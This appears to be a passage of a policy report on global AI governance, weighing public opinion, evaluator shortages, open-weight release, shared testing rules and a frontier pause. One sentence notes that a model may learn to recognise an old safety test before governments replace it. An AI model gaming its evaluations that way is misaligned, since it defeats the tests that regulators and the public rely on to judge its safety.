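The public's priorities don't match any of the three agendas. In 2026 the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. The most common fears about AI included job losses, loss of human control and misuse.

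Safety researchers would recognise the last two, but none of the three groups puts jobs first. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half considered promoting innovation that important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

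Many people in rich countries would go further than their governments. Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, according to the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax. Support for pausing the development of more powerful AI ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and only 30% to 40% wanted development to continue. Majorities in several of the countries would accept their country falling behind others if it made AI safer (Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*). AI companies issued prominent warnings in the month of the poll, so support may fall once the news changes.

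All six countries are rich, and opinion elsewhere is more favourable to AI. In the 15-country poll, Nigerians were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, report that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Some of that gap may come from the sample. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the survey was online, and that its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general.

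People can be optimistic about AI and still want rules for it. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people across 47 countries thought AI regulation was necessary, and that a clear majority in every country supported international law on AI. But respondents could say regulation was necessary without having to give anything up for it.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose between imaginary policies whose features varied at random, so the researchers could work out which features mattered most to them. Participants generally preferred safety to innovation, public rules to company self-regulation, and international to national governance. The strength of these preferences varied by country and by the use of AI.

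This is the best evidence that people outside rich countries also want safety. It doesn't show that Indians or Brazilians would accept a cap on frontier models, since "safety" in a policy package could also mean reliable medical software.

Public opinion conflicts most directly with the business agenda over data. Business associations want data to cross borders freely, but more than three quarters of respondents in the 15-country poll said it was important to keep their data inside their own country, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

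Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that employment, relationships and mental health raise more concern about AI than extinction does. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. If safety campaigners follow their advice and focus on these issues, they could win a law that protects jobs but leaves frontier models untested.

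### Money, meetings and experts

At current spending levels, safety research takes very little money away from development. Britain's £15 million fund for alignment research would cover less than 1% of the $3 billion that Guterres wants for capacity-building.

Diplomats' time is scarcer. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a New York University policy brief by Camelli and de Mooij (2026), reports that there were 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide by November 2025. A foreign ministry with one official for digital policy can follow only a handful of them. The brief adds that the UN gave the AI Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so the Dialogue relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff. Donors can therefore influence which topics get a workshop or a background paper.

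People who can evaluate a frontier model are probably scarcer still. A developer, a national testing institute and a government in Africa might all want to hire the same engineer, and the developer can usually pay the most. Training more evaluators would help both the safety and development agendas, while better scheduling of meetings would only share out the existing experts more fairly.

### Wider access and dangerous capabilities

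Most ways of spreading AI don't conflict with limits on dangerous capabilities. An AI system can screen patients for eye disease or teach mathematics without being able to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. Developers can also offer a powerful model as an online service, where they can watch for misuse and cut off a user who tries to build a weapon.

Open-weight models are a harder case because their main benefit and their main danger both come from the developer losing control once people download the model. A university in Nairobi can adapt such a model to Swahili, run it without sending patients' records abroad and keep using it whatever the US government decides, but a terrorist group can alter it just as freely.

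A reasonable compromise would be to allow open release until tests show that a model gives substantial help with something like a biological weapon. Existing open models would stay available, and so would new ones below the threshold. But as frontier models improved, more of the best ones would cross the threshold, and the free models available to a poor country would fall further behind the ones that rich customers pay for. Companies that release their weights, including Meta and several in China, would lose a way of competing.

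How much these agendas conflict depends on whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. Developers can filter material about weapons out of the training data, but a vaccine researcher and a bioterrorist need some of the same biology, and a model that finds software flaws can help to fix or exploit them. Unless filtering works well, governments will have to choose between open models and strict limits.

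Regional computing centres could make the choice less difficult. A centre could host a restricted model for local hospitals and universities, so their data could stay in the region. The centre would have to guard the model's weights as carefully as the developer does, and the region would still depend on the developer for updates.

### Common rules and strict rules

As Gill argued in Geneva, common rules can make it harder for companies to escape strict ones. Faveri and colleagues call it "regulatory venue shopping" when companies pick the country with the most convenient rules.

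How strict common rules are depends on which requirements countries agree to share. For example, country A might require an independent test before a model's release, while country B accepts the developer's own assessment.

- Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's approval. The developer gets approval in B and sells in A, so B's weaker rule applies in both.
- Under a common minimum, both countries require the independent test and either may ask for more. B's rule becomes stricter and A loses nothing.
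- Under a common test method, both countries use the same procedure and report results in the same format, but each sets its own pass mark. The developer pays for one test, and A can still refuse a model that B allows.

A common test method avoids most of the conflict and would give companies much of the saving they want. But it would not stop a developer from moving to a country with weaker rules, so countries would also need a common minimum standard for catastrophic risks.

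Governments find it hard to agree on a minimum because they mean different things by safety. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) notes that even allies with similar values define levels of risk differently, and that China defines risk more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. A European regulator that accepted every Chinese safety approval might be relying on some tests that check for political criticism.

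Stanford HAI reports that in a Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. People therefore trusted the United States and China, the two countries with the most frontier developers, less than they trusted the EU.

Common rules are also slow to change. If 30 governments have to approve every new test, a model may learn to recognise the old one long before they replace it. The governments could agree on the test's purpose, such as measuring how much a model helps with biological weapons, and leave the details to a technical committee that can act within weeks.

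### Capacity-building and safety

Capacity-building can supply the evaluators that safety rules depend on. Many states have no infrastructure for safety testing, according to Camelli and de Mooij. If such a state required every imported model to pass a safety test, its officials would have to accept the developer's word or ban the model.

But not all capacity-building produces evaluators. A country that receives $20 million for AI could spend most of it on chips, or it could hire 40 evaluators at $80,000 a year each for six years. The chips would help local companies, which have a good claim to them, but would do little for enforcement. If an agreement promises "capacity" but does not specify which kind, whoever writes the budget will decide.

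Building capacity everywhere first would also leave frontier models without binding limits for a long time, because training evaluators takes years and new models come out every few months. American and Chinese institutions produce most of the leading models, so their governments could avoid this delay by testing those models before release. Other countries could use the results while they train their own evaluators.

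Countries that rely on American tests of American models would still need some experts of their own to judge whether those tests are trustworthy and fit local conditions. Making models safe where they are developed and building capacity in other countries therefore support each other, as long as governments work on both at once.

### Proposals that combine the agendas

#### Shared evaluation with access

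Camelli and de Mooij propose a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with annexes that governments could negotiate over the first two AI Dialogues. One annex would set up a common way to evaluate frontier models, with shared categories of risk and thresholds for disclosure. Another would cover access to AI through regional centres, shared computing power, multilingual datasets and a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme. A third would make national rules more compatible through minimum documentation requirements and templates for mutual recognition.

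Each group would get something it wants and give something up. Developers would get compatible rules but lose some secrecy, and perhaps some control over release dates. Rich governments would have to pay for access. The United States and China would have to let others help decide how to test their companies' models. Poorer countries would give up the least, though they might have to accept that some models would not be available to download.

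The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, promising civilian nuclear technology to states that agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. The states that accepted these limits also wanted the technology. Limits on frontier AI would fall mainly on two countries that already have the technology, so an offer of access gives them no reason to agree.

Poorer countries can also offer access to their markets. If India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria jointly refused to buy untested models, developers could lose hundreds of millions of potential users. But the four governments would have to accept going without the newest models for a while, and each would be tempted to make its own deal.

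There are also practical obstacles. The AI Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so governments would probably need a separate mandate to negotiate the Roadmap, and a voluntary fund may receive no money. But Norway paid for the policy brief and also helps lead the coalition that wants frontier models under control, so at least one rich government has shown interest in joining the two agendas.

#### Red lines for surveillance and weapons

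After the Geneva meeting, civil society coalitions proposed red lines covering both mass surveillance and weapons of mass destruction. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, the coalitions wanted the co-chairs to include these red lines in their summary, but the red lines were not among the four areas of convergence.

*Drawing the Line* (2026), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, gives the human rights argument for such limits. Some harms come from poor design, and better safeguards can reduce them. Others are inherent in a system's purpose, so no safeguard is enough. For example, a system that tracks everyone's face in public does the most damage when it works perfectly. Global Partners Digital argues that these red lines would simply apply existing human rights law to AI.

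That reasoning fits surveillance better than weapons. General-purpose models aren't built to make nerve gas, so the danger comes from what they can do rather than their purpose. A ban on mass surveillance would require inspectors to check what police forces buy and how they use it, while a ban on models that help with weapons would require inspectors to test models before release. The two bans need different experts, but both need the monitoring capacity that Global Partners Digital asks governments to fund.

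The two bans would also restrict different parties. A ban on surveillance would take a tool away from governments, including some whose votes a treaty would need, while a ban on help with weapons would mainly restrict developers, and hardly any government would publicly defend such help. Combining the bans would bring human rights groups and safety researchers together, but a government that relies on facial recognition could then reject the whole treaty.

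Negotiators could avoid this by writing separate protocols under one treaty. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works this way, and a state can join by accepting any two of its protocols. Human rights groups might fairly object that governments would accept the limits on companies but not those on themselves.

### When the conflict is real

A pause in frontier development, or a binding cap on model capabilities, is the hardest measure to reconcile with the other agendas, because better models could do the most good where doctors, teachers and engineers are scarce. A two-year delay in AI diagnosis would matter less to a rich patient, who can see a specialist in the meantime, than to a poor patient, who may have nobody else to ask. Most of the people calling for a pause live in countries that could cope with the delay.

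A pause would also hurt companies. A firm that had planned its products around the next generation of models would have to redesign them, and a developer that was catching up might never get the chance to overtake the leaders. Extra money and better-organised meetings would not remove these losses, because a pause works by delaying new models.

As a rough calculation, suppose that better models would prevent 100,000 deaths a year in poor countries, so a two-year pause would lead to 200,000 deaths. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a pause that lowered its probability by one in 40,000 would prevent as many deaths, on average, as it caused. Many safety researchers believe a pause would lower the probability by far more.

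But the same calculation would justify almost any restriction, since nobody can measure a probability that small. A pause might also achieve nothing if some developers ignored it, or raise the risk if only the more careful ones stopped. So the argument for a pause depends on evidence that it would bind every leading developer and that researchers would use the time to improve their tests.

The argument against a pause is also weakened by the fact that today's models would stay in use. Many people don't benefit from these models yet because their clinics lack staff, electricity or internet access, and a more capable model would not fix that. Camelli and de Mooij cite ITU figures showing that more than 150 countries have no major computing hub for AI. In the first year or two of a pause, governments and companies could prevent many deaths by bringing existing systems to more places.

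Frontier AI research also leads to the smaller, cheaper models that poorer countries need most, so the benefits they miss would add up with each year of a pause. A government that proposes a pause should therefore set an end date, say which test results would justify an extension, and give the countries that the delay would hurt most a say in that decision.
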